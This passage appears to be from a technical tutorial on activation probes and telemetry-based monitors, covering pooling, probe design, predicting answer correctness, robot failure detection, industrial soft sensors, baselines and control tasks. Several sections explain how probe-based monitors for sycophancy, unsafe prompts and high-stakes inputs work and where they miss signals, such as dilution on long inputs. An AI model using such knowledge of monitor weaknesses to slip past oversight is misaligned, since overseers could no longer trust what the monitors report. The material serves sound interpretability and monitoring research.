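Whether mean pooling or the last token works better depends on where the evidence is in the text. Bajwa and Poesio tested their high-stakes probes on 2,984 real conversations, where the clues can be anywhere. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.774 with mean pooling and 0.69 with the last token. For sycophancy, a last-token probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.879. The replies in that dataset followed a template and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging mixed one informative token with many uninformative ones. The research group EleutherAI likewise found that mean pooling usually did better than the last token on one collection of datasets and usually did worse on another.

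A long input with a short suspicious passage shows how far averaging can go wrong. Suppose 10 consecutive tokens score +5 and the other 9,990 score −1. The mean is

(10 × 5 − 9,990 × 1) / 10,000 = −0.994,

which is almost the same as the −1 of an entirely harmless input. The highest ten-token average is +5, so the passage stands out clearly.

The price of taking a maximum is that every window gets a chance to raise a false alarm. If a harmless window exceeds the threshold with probability 1 in 100,000, and an input has 100,000 independent windows, the chance of at least one false alarm is

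1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%.

To bring this down to 1%, the builder would have to raise the threshold until only about one harmless window in ten million exceeded it. The true rate is usually lower, because real windows overlap and share a topic and so are not independent. But the rate still grows with input length, so a threshold set on short inputs will cause too many false alarms on long ones.

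A moving average is a cheap alternative for a monitor that runs token by token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a version that updates

*m*ⱼ = α*s*ⱼ + (1 − α)*m*ⱼ₋₁

and takes the highest value of *m*. With α = 0.5 and a background of −1, the ten-token passage lifts *m* to 4.99, while a single stray token with a score of +5 lifts it only to 2. On long inputs to Google's Gemini, their own maximum-based probes did better than mean pooling.

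### The form of the probe

The commonest form is logistic regression with a penalty. For training states *h*ᵢ with yes-or-no labels *z*ᵢ, let *p*ᵢ = σ(*w*·*h*ᵢ + *b*). Fitting means choosing *w* and *b* to minimise

−Σᵢ [*z*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *z*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)] + λ‖*w*‖².

The first part is large when the probe gives a low probability to the true label. The second, called an L2 penalty, discourages large weights. The penalty matters because a state often has more activations than the builder has examples, and then some weighted sum will almost always separate the training cases perfectly, even if the labels are random. The builder picks λ using the validation set, and should standardise the activations first, since the penalty otherwise falls hardest on those with small values.

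For a numerical quantity, such as a success rate, ridge regression replaces the first part with the squared error:

Σᵢ (*z*ᵢ − *w*·*h*ᵢ − *b*)² + λ‖*w*‖².

If *H* is the matrix with one state per row, and the builder has subtracted the averages from both states and labels, the solution is *w* = (*H*ᵀ*H* + λ*I*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*z*.

The difference of class means needs no fitting. The builder averages the states of the true cases, μ₁, and of the others, μ₀, and uses

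*w* = μ₁ − μ₀, score(*h*) = (*h* − ½(μ₁ + μ₀))·*w* / ‖*w*‖.

The difference of means has no settings to tune, but it does not account for how activations vary together. Suppose one activation equals *z* + *u*, where *u* is noise unrelated to *z*, and another equals *u*. The second has the same average in both classes, so the difference of means gives it no weight and leaves the noise in the probe's output. Logistic regression can learn to subtract the second activation from the first and recover *z* exactly. In Bajwa and Poesio's test on real conversations, the difference of means scored 0.737 with mean pooling, a little below logistic regression's 0.774.

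A small multilayer network adds a step between the state and the sum:

*g*(*h*) = σ(*v*·max(0, *Wh* + *c*) + *b*).

Each row of *W* computes its own weighted sum, and the max sets negative results to zero. This lets the probe detect combinations of activations that no single weighted sum can, such as exactly one of two activations being high.

An attention probe learns which tokens to weigh. It has one vector, *q*, for relevance and another, *v*, for the evidence itself:

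*a*ⱼ = exp(*q*·*h*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*q*·*h*ₖ), *g* = σ(Σⱼ *a*ⱼ(*v*·*h*ⱼ) + *b*).

If *q* is zero, all tokens get the same weight and the result is mean pooling. EleutherAI starts training from this point. A probe can use several pairs of *q* and *v*, called heads, in parallel. EleutherAI found that probes with eight heads mostly beat mean pooling on its first collection of datasets, while results with one head were mixed. On the second collection, eight heads had no clear advantage over reading only the last token.

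Learned weights reduce dilution but do not remove it. If the relevance score *q*·*h*ⱼ of the ten suspicious tokens in the earlier example exceeds that of the others by a fixed amount, a lead of 0.6 is enough to make the weighted average positive in an input of 100 tokens. An input of 10,000 tokens requires a lead of 5.3. Training on only short inputs puts little pressure on a probe to learn such a large gap.

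A stronger probe can find more, but it may also compute the answer itself. For example, the rummy network's activations could contain little more than a copy of the discards and draws. A large enough probe could work out the opponent's likely cards from that copy, as a separate belief model would, so its success would not show that the rummy network had inferred anything. This doesn't matter if the builder only wants a good estimate, but to support a claim about the system itself, they need a simple probe or a comparison with an equally strong predictor that reads only the inputs.

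Stronger probes are not reliably more accurate either. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared linear and multilayer probes on the language model GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting. The multilayer probe better predicted whether the majority of five answers would be right, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.64. But when the probes ranked competition problems by the model's success rate, the multilayer probe's ranking had a correlation of only 0.11 with the true one, against 0.40 for the linear probe. Multilayer probes also vary more with their random starting weights, so Kramár and colleagues trained many copies and chose among them using validation data.

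### Predicting whether an answer will be right

One well-studied kind of probe predicts whether a language model's answer will be correct, before the model writes anything. A system could use such a probe to send hard questions to a stronger model or a person without waiting for a wrong answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built such probes for six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and graded the answer automatically. The probe was the difference between the mean activations for questions the model got right and for those it got wrong.

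They chose the layer using 10,000 general-knowledge questions set aside from TriviaQA, testing every second layer of the smaller models and every fourth layer of the larger ones. They then trained the probe on other TriviaQA questions and tested it on still others, and on different subjects without retraining. The table gives the AUROCs. "Cities" contains questions about which country a city is in, "arithmetic" contains sums such as 5 plus 2, and GSM8K contains mathematical word problems that take several steps.

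| Model | Layer chosen | TriviaQA | Cities | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 of 32 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 of 80 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22 of 28 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 44 of 64 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 of 32 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Ministral 8B | 18 of 36 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

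The probes gave robust results with about 160 training questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. They also transferred better than predictors that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained only on a separate model's numerical summary of each question's text. These predictors beat the probes on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but scored only 0.66 to 0.71 on Cities. This suggests that the activations contain information about the model's own knowledge, not just about which topics tend to be hard.

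The probe usually worked better than asking the models to state their confidence. On arithmetic, though, the 70-billion-parameter model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91, against the probe's 0.84. Some models also answered "I don't know" to certain questions, and these counted as wrong answers. They clustered at the low end of the probe's scores, so the probe was partly predicting that the model would decline to answer. Some of the probes' success may come from this easier task.

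On GSM8K the probes were close to guessing, and more trivia questions did not help. The choice of layer explains part of this. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a probe on layer 32 would have scored 0.63 on GSM8K instead of 0.50, and 0.98 on arithmetic instead of 0.84. These figures are slightly inflated because the layer was chosen using the same datasets, but they show that the best layer for trivia can be poor for mathematics.

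A probe can predict success in mathematics from a model's activations when it is trained on mathematics problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted penalised logistic regression to such problems for two models specialised in mathematics, which answered without random sampling. The probes reached average AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.79, compared with 0.64 and 0.68 for a predictor based on the words in the problem. These models differ from those in the trivia experiments, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that trivia and mathematics need different probes.

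Prediction became harder when the model reasoned for longer. From low to high reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B's success rate rose from 87% to 92%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This is probably because the outcome then depends more on steps the model has yet to take. The higher success rate also leaves fewer failures to train the probe on.

### Telemetry and a robot that needs no failure data

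Only someone who can look inside the system can read its activations. Customers of a closed model and operators of most machines have only telemetry, such as outputs, timings and sensor readings. A probe that reads telemetry is also easier to reuse on a new version of the system, because retraining can change what each activation means but not what a thermometer measures. Activations and telemetry can also be used together.

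*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two warning signs to warn when a robot is about to fail. The robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Collecting failures to train a probe would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so the paper uses signs that require no examples of failure.

The first is the distance from familiar activations. Seligmann and colleagues ran the model over its own training data and recorded the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the activations just before the output. In use, they compute the squared Mahalanobis distance

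*d*² = (*h* − μ)ᵀ(Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹(*h* − μ),

where λ is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. It measures each deviation relative to the usual variation. If an activation with a standard deviation of 2 is off by 4, it adds 4 to *d*², but if its standard deviation is 0.5, it adds 64. The models start each plan from random noise, which also affects the activations, so Seligmann and colleagues use the same noise every time for this measurement. They compute a distance for each planned step and keep the largest.

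The second sign is inconsistency between successive plans. If the robot plans 50 movements, carries out 20 and plans again, the last 30 of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 30 of the new one. The score is the average gap between the two planned positions of the gripper, divided by how far the new plan moves it, so a mismatch counts for more during slow, precise work. A robot may change its plan once for good reasons, so the score is smoothed over time:

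*s*ₜ = 0.9*s*ₜ₋₁ + 0.1*ŝ*ₜ,

where *ŝ*ₜ is the latest gap. An alarm goes off if either sign passes its own threshold, which Seligmann and colleagues set on calibration runs.

They tested two models on six real tasks, such as stacking blocks, with about 80 attempts each. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of failures the detector catches and the share of its alarms that are correct, with 1 being perfect. Across the twelve pairings of model and task, the scores average 0.89 for inconsistency alone, 0.82 for distance alone and 0.86 for the combination. The combination falls between the two because it also includes the false alarms from distance, the weaker sign.

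Seligmann and colleagues argue for the combination because each sign misses failures that the other catches. Inconsistency reveals jerky, erratic movement, while distance is better at detecting when a robot keeps repeating the same failed move. A builder without failure data can't tell in advance which kind of failure will be more common, so it is reasonable to use both. The combination can also give earlier warnings. In simulation, it scored 0.18 for one model on a measure of detection time (lower is better), compared with 0.27 for inconsistency alone. The other model showed no gain, scoring 0.47 with the combination and 0.46 with inconsistency alone.

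The detector adds only 1 to 2% to the robot's planning time. However, it requires access to the model's training data, and it can miss failures in familiar settings, such as when the robot stops early or does not follow the instruction. A robot may also succeed in an unfamiliar situation, so unfamiliarity does not always mean failure.

### Soft sensors

Industrial engineers have long built predictors, called soft sensors, from telemetry alone. *Modern Soft-Sensing Modeling Methods for Fermentation Processes* defines a soft sensor as a combination of hardware sensors and software that uses well-measured variables to estimate ones that are hard to measure directly.

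Cement grinding is a typical case. A mill crushes the material, a separator removes the fine powder, and the rest goes back for another pass. Fineness is one of cement's most important properties, but laboratories usually measure such properties only every hour or every few hours. In the meantime, the plant may grind the cement too coarsely and have to discard it, or grind it too finely and waste energy. In *An Algorithm for Soft Sensor Development for a Class of Processes*, Stanišić, Mejić and colleagues (2024) estimated fineness continuously from signals that the mill already recorded.

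The timing of the sensor's inputs matters, as the choice of token does in a language model. Material takes time to pass through the mill, so the powder coming out now depends on what went in earlier, and inputs all taken from the same moment would mix measurements of different material. Stanišić and colleagues used an earlier published method to select the soft sensor's ten inputs and a time delay for each. The sensor reads the feed rate from 19 minutes ago, the pressure before the mill from 28 minutes ago and the current speed of the separator. It reads the flow of rejected material twice, from 25 minutes ago and from 1 minute ago.

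The plant makes several types of cement, and the signals form a different cluster for each. Stanišić and colleagues chose a network whose units each respond to one region of the input space:

*y* = ω₀ + Σᵢ ωᵢ exp(−‖*x* − *c*ᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²).

Here *x* holds the ten inputs, *c*ᵢ is the centre of a region, σᵢ its width and ωᵢ its weight. Their main contribution is an algorithm that builds this network automatically, adding centres one at a time until the gain in accuracy no longer justifies the extra complexity. They used 3,600 samples, 70% for training and 30% for validation, then ran the sensor live in the plant and compared its estimates with laboratory values.

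In that test, the sensor explained 80% of the variation in fineness (an *R*² of 0.80), against 47% for an earlier soft sensor that used an ordinary neural network. Its mean squared error was 0.0103, against 0.0167. Dividing the mean squared error by 1 − *R*² gives the variance of the laboratory values, which should be the same for both sensors if they were tested on the same data, but it comes to 0.050 for the new sensor and 0.032 for the old one. Either the two sensors were compared with different laboratory values or one of the figures is wrong, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

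*Causal Feature Selection Framework for Stable Soft Sensor Modeling* (Chen, Li and Zio, 2026) presents another automatic way to choose the inputs and delays. The method tests how well the recent course of the target reconstructs each candidate signal at different delays. According to the paper's theory, a signal that influences the target leaves traces in it, and the reconstruction is best at the delay with which the influence arrives. The method keeps the signals whose score passes a threshold, which is set by the soft sensor's performance on validation data. In two industrial cases, it reduced the typical prediction error by about 9% on average compared with the best existing selection method.

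## Checking that the score reflects the system's state

A probe that scores well on held-out cases may still reveal little about the system. The evaluation may leak the answer, or the answer may be so obvious from the input that almost any predictor would find it. To check, a builder compares the probe's score with the best achievable score, and then with the scores of simpler predictors.

### The ceiling

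The internal state *h* can't contain more information about *z* than the observations *x* do. Anyone who has *x* and a copy of the network can run the network on *x*, obtain *h* and apply any probe to it, so anything about *z* that can be predicted from *h* can also be predicted from *x*. If the network also uses random numbers, they can draw their own, since numbers unrelated to *z* don't help to predict it.

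In symbols, knowing *h* as well as *x* adds nothing, so *I(z; x, h)* = *I(z; x)*. The left side also equals what *h* reveals plus what *x* adds to it, which gives

*I(z; h)* + *I(z; x | h)* = *I(z; x)*.

The term *I(z; x | h)* is the information about *z* that the network has lost. It can't be negative, so *I(z; h)* ≤ *I(z; x)*.

In a small game the ceiling is easy to calculate. Kuhn poker uses three cards, a king, a queen and a jack. Two players get one each, and the higher card wins if nobody folds. Suppose the system holds the queen and the opponent acts first, always betting with the king and betting with the jack one time in three. Six typical deals look like this:

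| Opponent's card | Bets | Checks (declines to bet) |
|---|---|---|
| King | 3 | 0 |
| Jack | 1 | 2 |

The opponent's card is the king with probability 3/4 after a bet, and is certainly the jack after a check. The best rule is to guess the king after a bet and the jack after a check, which is right in five deals out of six, or 83.3%. Identifying the card takes one bit of information, and the opponent's action provides 0.46 bits.

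A probe that scores 95% over 1,000 such hands almost certainly has a leak, because chance would move an ideal predictor's score by only about 1.2 percentage points. The builder may have logged the activations too late, or used one random seed for both the deal and the network's own random choices. Over only 20 hands, though, an ideal predictor would score 95% or higher about 13% of the time.

The ceiling also depends on how often the opponent bluffs. If the opponent bets the jack with probability *b*, the best possible accuracy is 1 − *b*/2, so 95% would be legitimate against someone who bluffs one time in ten. Counting the bluffs in the log is a useful check before looking for a bug.

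For most quantities in language models, nobody can calculate the ceiling. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) identified a deeper difficulty with probing the language model BERT. Two different sentences practically never produce identical activations, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about *z* as the text does. Much the same would hold for an untrained network that kept its inputs distinct. Knowing that the information is present therefore tells us little, and it is more useful to compare how easily a predictor can extract it.

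### Five baselines

| Baseline | What it means if the probe does better |
|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer | The score doesn't come from one answer being common |
| The same probe on the raw inputs | The network has made *z* easier to read than it was in the input |
| The same probe on an untrained network | Training contributed, not just the network's wiring |
| The system's output confidence | The state reveals something that this output signal does not |
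| The same probe on random labels | The probe isn't succeeding by memorising alone |

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) subtracts the accuracy of the strongest baseline from the probe's peak accuracy. The baselines are always predicting the majority answer and classifiers given only the question. The probe counts as evidence about the model's internals only if the difference is positive.

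### Raw inputs

For the rummy network, the raw-input baseline would be a linear layer on its 527 input numbers. For language models, researchers usually use a classifier on word counts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes one that predicts whether a prompt is unsafe. Each prompt is converted to a list with one number, called a TF-IDF score, for each word in the vocabulary. The score is based on how often the word occurs in the prompt, with more weight for words that appear in fewer prompts. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word. The paper's baseline is the best of several classifiers, including this one and others that use word pairs, short character sequences or prompt length.

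Classifiers that use only word counts can do surprisingly well. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) probed for the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts exam questions by the kind of thinking they require. Word counts alone reached 73% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word-count classifier detected sycophantic replies from Gemma-3-12B with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on two datasets, and the activation probes were only 0.01 to 0.03 better. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08.

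Activations add more when the meaning depends on how words combine. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 from activations and 0.83 from word counts, which don't capture that "not bad" is praise. A builder can also write test cases in which the surface cues suggest the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such requests to test probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. The probes were right 79% of the time, and the stronger text-only classifiers about 62%. A lead on these misleading cases is better evidence that the score reflects the system's state than a lead on ordinary cases, where the cue and the quantity usually go together.

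A word-count baseline may score well only because the test data resemble the training data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trained such a baseline on synthetic conversations, and it did much worse than the attention probe on separate evaluation datasets.

Word counts also differ from activations in form, which makes the two harder to compare. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tested whether a model's activations reveal a text's authorship, therefore added a probe on the average input embedding. Input embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the network processes them. This baseline uses the same type of predictor but excludes the network's computation.

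Sometimes a baseline shows that a whole benchmark is unsuitable. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined methods in which a second language model reads the activations of the first and answers questions about them in words. One fine-tuned method answered 64% of factual questions correctly when both models were Llama 3.1 8B. The same model also scored 64% when given only the original text and the question. With Ministral, the score was 68% from the text alone and 61% with the activation method.

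Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as the fine-tuned method on most of the six question types. So the activations may have served mainly as a copy of the text, and the answers may have come from the second model's own knowledge.

Comparing a probe with a text classifier can also show when information arises. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed models that must decide whether to intervene. Before a model had reasoned, the probes did only modestly better than a classifier that read the prompt, which gave little reason to think that the model had already decided. After the reasoning, the probes did much better than the classifier. But the classifier still read only the prompt, and the written reasoning may already have stated the decision, so the larger gap may come from text the classifier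 didn't see.

### When the text already states the answer

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Kirin tested whether a probe could predict from a model's activations, before the model answered, whether its answer would be right. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for every token. It answered synthetic logic questions, each asking whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In the original test, the probe read everything up to the line that begins "FINAL ANSWER".

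Adding the activations to surface features, such as the length of the answer and the model's confidence in its tokens, raised the AUROC by 0.111 over 680 questions. Earlier versions of the paper called the result "strictly pre-answer". Kirin later audited the text and found that 56% of the answers to 510 of those questions had stated the correct conclusion before the cut. The probe could therefore have been checking a stated answer instead of predicting one.

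A second task, grade-school mathematics, had a subtler leak. To keep the answer out of the probe's input, Kirin had cut each text at the first appearance of the correct number or at the final-answer line, whichever came first. Texts that contained the correct number therefore tended to end earlier, so a text's endpoint depended on its label. Many labels were also wrong in a sense, because much of what they recorded was whether the model had run out of tokens. On a fresh set of problems, 60.6% of answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, compared with 94.2% of the answers that could be parsed with a limit of 448.

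Kirin then generated new logic questions and read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, keeping answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. However, the probe may only have been detecting how hard each question was. On 1,164 further questions, token confidence plus simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the activations did. Adding the activations to this baseline improved it by about 0.05, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no improvement.

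Question difficulty can't fully explain the probe's scores, though. When Kirin compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same visible tokens did about as well, so a sufficiently good reader can get much of this information from the text.

Similar shortcuts are likely wherever a probe reads a model's written reasoning. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem all predict correctness. The probe's builder can add these as features to the baseline, or compare cases that match on them.

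### Output confidence

To measure what a probe adds to a language model's output confidence, Carmichael used a partial correlation. Let *s* be the probe's score, ℓ the model's loss on a token (how badly it predicted it) and *c* the model's confidence. Carmichael converted all three to ranks, predicted *s* and ℓ from *c* by linear regression, and correlated the two sets of errors:

ρ = corr(*s* − *ŝ*(*c*), ℓ − ℓ̂(*c*)).

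If the probe merely repeats the confidence, nothing is left to correlate and ρ is near zero.

In the small language model GPT-2, the raw correlation was 0.514. It fell to 0.289 after controlling for confidence, and to 0.211 after also controlling for entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. Carmichael also trained a small network on the final layer to predict the loss. Controlling for that prediction and confidence left a correlation of 0.140, so an earlier layer contained information about the loss that this network did not recover. The share of the raw correlation that confidence explained ranged from 44% to 76% across models, so a builder has to measure it for each model.

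On some tasks the probe adds almost nothing over measures of the model's confidence. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) predicted whether code written by two models was correct. For DiffuCoder, the probe's AUROC was 0.842 and the best confidence measure's was 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, confidence did better, at 0.703 against the probe's 0.677. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that confidence detected hallucinations better than probes did in every model it tested above 410 million parameters. The paper argues that the probe is useful there because it can give a warning before the model has written any output to measure.

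The ranking of the signals can also depend on the scoring method. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), probes matched or beat output-based confidence before any adjustment. After the researchers adjusted each signal so that its probabilities better matched the observed frequencies, the output-based signals generally had the smaller calibration error, but the linear probe still had the best Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Comparing a trained probe with an unadjusted confidence score favours the probe, because only the probe was trained on labels.

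### Untrained networks and random labels

A probe can do well on a network with random weights, as it did with Alain and Bengio's digit-recognition network, because an untrained network still passes on much of its input and combines the numbers in many ways, some of which happen to help the probe. Researchers used an untrained network as a baseline for the Othello-playing network, among others. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they ran ELMo's word representations through an untrained recurrent network. A linear probe was right 96.3% of the time on the untrained network and 97.2% on ELMo's first layer.

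The likely reason is that most words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe that can identify the word can memorise the answer, and any network that preserves the word's identity will do. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, so that "dog" might count as a verb wherever it appeared, and trained the same type of probe to predict these labels. The labels have no linguistic pattern, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined

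selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra tenth of a point on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because it could learn arbitrary labels nearly as well. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by a tenth of a point. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off some of the network's units during training, did not improve selectivity.

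Selectivity also changed how the layers compared:

| What the linear probe read | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

Although a probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on the untrained network, it must have relied more on something that training had produced, because word identities are harder to read from that layer and the probe had less to memorise from. The untrained baseline is easier to beat on tasks that depend on context. When Hewitt and Liang trained a simple probe to predict which word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically, it reached 79.9% accuracy on the untrained network and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer.

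For a card-playing agent, a builder could randomly label each card yes or no and train the probe to output the label of the card on top of the discard pile. A high score would mean that the probe can learn arbitrary rules about whatever the state copies from the input.

A different check is to shuffle the real labels among the training cases, so that no rule connects them to the states. A probe of any size should then do no better than chance on new cases. If one does better, the evaluation has a fault. Carmichael's shuffled-label probes on GPT-2 had an average correlation of 0.014, compared with 0.292 for the probe trained on the real labels.

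Pimentel and colleagues reject selectivity as a way to choose a probe. They argue that learning the task and finding the information are the same thing, and that the best probe is the most accurate one because it gives the closest estimate of the information in the state. They still use a baseline, measuring how much more a probe can learn from a word's activations than from the word without its context. BERT's activations gave more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. They gave more about grammatical relations in all eleven, but at most 12% more. Choosing the most accurate probe suits a builder who only needs a good estimate of *z*.

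Random labels can also give a misleading measure of selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that extracts the property with a prompt, and it scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would have been the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the state may still contain information that helps predict random labels. This seems right, since each word always gets the same label and the state usually identifies the word.

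### Description length

Accuracy says how well a probe ends up doing, but not how hard it was to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both at once by treating the probe as a way to compress the labels. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the internal states, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits them in blocks. For the first block there is no probe yet, so each label costs log₂ *K* bits, where *K* is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block, and so on. If the first block has *n*₁ labels, the total is

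*L* = *n*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*(*z*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all later labels and *p* comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.1 costs 3.3 bits. The total is short if the probe learns the labels from few examples, which it can do only if they follow a simple pattern in the states.

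Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a larger probe. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3%) than for the real parts of speech (93.7%), which would suggest that the layer encodes the random labels better. Code length, where lower is better, correctly favored the real parts of speech (173,000 bits) over the random labels (302,000 bits). Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of the ten probe settings they tried on that layer, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten.

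Code length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another experiment on parts of speech, accuracy on the first layer above the word representations was 97.8% with ELMo's trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, but the code was about 50% longer with the random weights. Measuring code length takes little more than training the existing probe several times on growing portions of the data. A code length is informative only when compared with that of another state or set of labels on the same cases.

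### What training keeps and discards

Another way to separate the system's contribution from the probe's is to watch the state change during training. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) did this with agents with a recurrent memory in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. They compared the memory with the correct posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign after the same observations, rather than with the truth. In the poker example, the posterior after a bet is 3/4 for the king. A system that tracks the odds perfectly would match it every time, even though it can't always name the right card. Using the posterior as the target removes the ceiling on the score, but it requires complete knowledge of the environment's rules.

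One environment was a T-shaped maze. At the start, the agent sees a sign showing whether the treasure is up or down at the far end of a corridor. It has to remember the sign for 50 steps and then turn the correct way. Lambrechts and colleagues trained five types of recurrent network to predict the reward of each action. During training, they regularly used a separate neural network to estimate the mutual information between memory and posterior. The mutual information rose along with the agents' rewards. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, close to the maximum of 6.67, and no agent with less than 5 bits earned the full reward.

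Of the 6.67 bits in total, about 5.67 describe the agent's position in the corridor, and only one describes the side of the treasure. A memory could hold more than 5 bits and still lack the one the agent needs to choose the correct turn, so a builder who probes for several things at once should report each separately.

Lambrechts and colleagues next added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and let the agent see noisy readings of them. During training, the agent's memory came to share more information with the posterior for the maze and less with the posterior for the drifting variables. The trend continued long after the agent had found the best strategy. The same happened in a second environment, where the agent climbed a mountain guided only by noisy altitude readings.

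Some of the useless information remained. With four drifting variables, the memory still held more bits about them than about the maze, because there was more to know about them. A probe's ability to decode a quantity is therefore weak evidence that the system needs it. A rise in the probe's score during training is better evidence, though it still doesn't prove that the system uses the quantity.

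### What a failed probe shows

When a probe does no better than its baselines, the quantity may be absent from the state. If a strong predictor trained on the raw inputs also fails, the observations probably did not contain the quantity. If that predictor succeeds, the network may have discarded the information because it wasn't useful for the task, as the maze agents did with much of what they observed about the drifting variables.

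The network can also lose information that would be useful to an observer. Carmichael followed the model Pythia 1.4B through its training. Early on, a probe's scores had a correlation of 0.314 with the model's loss after controlling for confidence. By the end, the correlation had fallen to 0.106, although the model had become steadily better at predicting text. A smaller model from the same series ended at 0.246. A probe that works on one version of a system may therefore fail on a better one, and using a larger probe may not help.

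Alternatively, the state may encode the quantity in a form that the probe can't detect. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. So before reporting that something is absent, a builder should try a nonlinear probe, other layers and another way of coding the labels. In Llama 3.2 3B, Carmichael's linear probe found almost no signal beyond confidence. A nonlinear probe with tuned settings raised the correlation only from 0.088 to 0.102, and no layer did much better. This makes a hidden encoding less likely but doesn't rule it out.

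The builder may also have used too little data. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Carmichael's probe detected almost no signal with fewer than 450 training tokens per activation, or about 400,000 in total, and a clear signal above 600 per activation. The results with too little data also varied very little between runs, so narrow error bars would have made the false negative look reliable. To check for this problem, the builder can train the same probe, on the same number of cases, to predict something that the state must contain, such as the agent's own cards. If that fails too, the probe or the data is probably at fault.

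## Checking whether the system uses what the probe reads

A probe that beats every baseline shows that the state contains *z* in a readable form, but the system's behaviour may not depend on *z*. The maze agents, for example, kept a record of drifting variables that had no effect on their reward.

Someone who only wants a good estimate of the opponent's cards doesn't need to know whether the network uses what the probe reads. But an accurate probe isn't enough to show that the rummy network holds a card back *because* it predicts the opponent will want it. A monitor is also less dependable if the behaviour doesn't depend on what the probe reads, since the behaviour may then change while the probe's score stays the same. To test for this dependence, the builder has to change the state and see whether the behaviour changes.

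### Steering and removal

In a steering test, the builder edits the state so that the probe's estimate changes, then compares the resulting behaviour with a case in which the new value is true. Let *s* = *w*·*h* + *b* be a linear probe's sum before the edit. The smallest change that moves it to a chosen value *t* is

*h*′ = *h* + ((*t* − *s*) / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.

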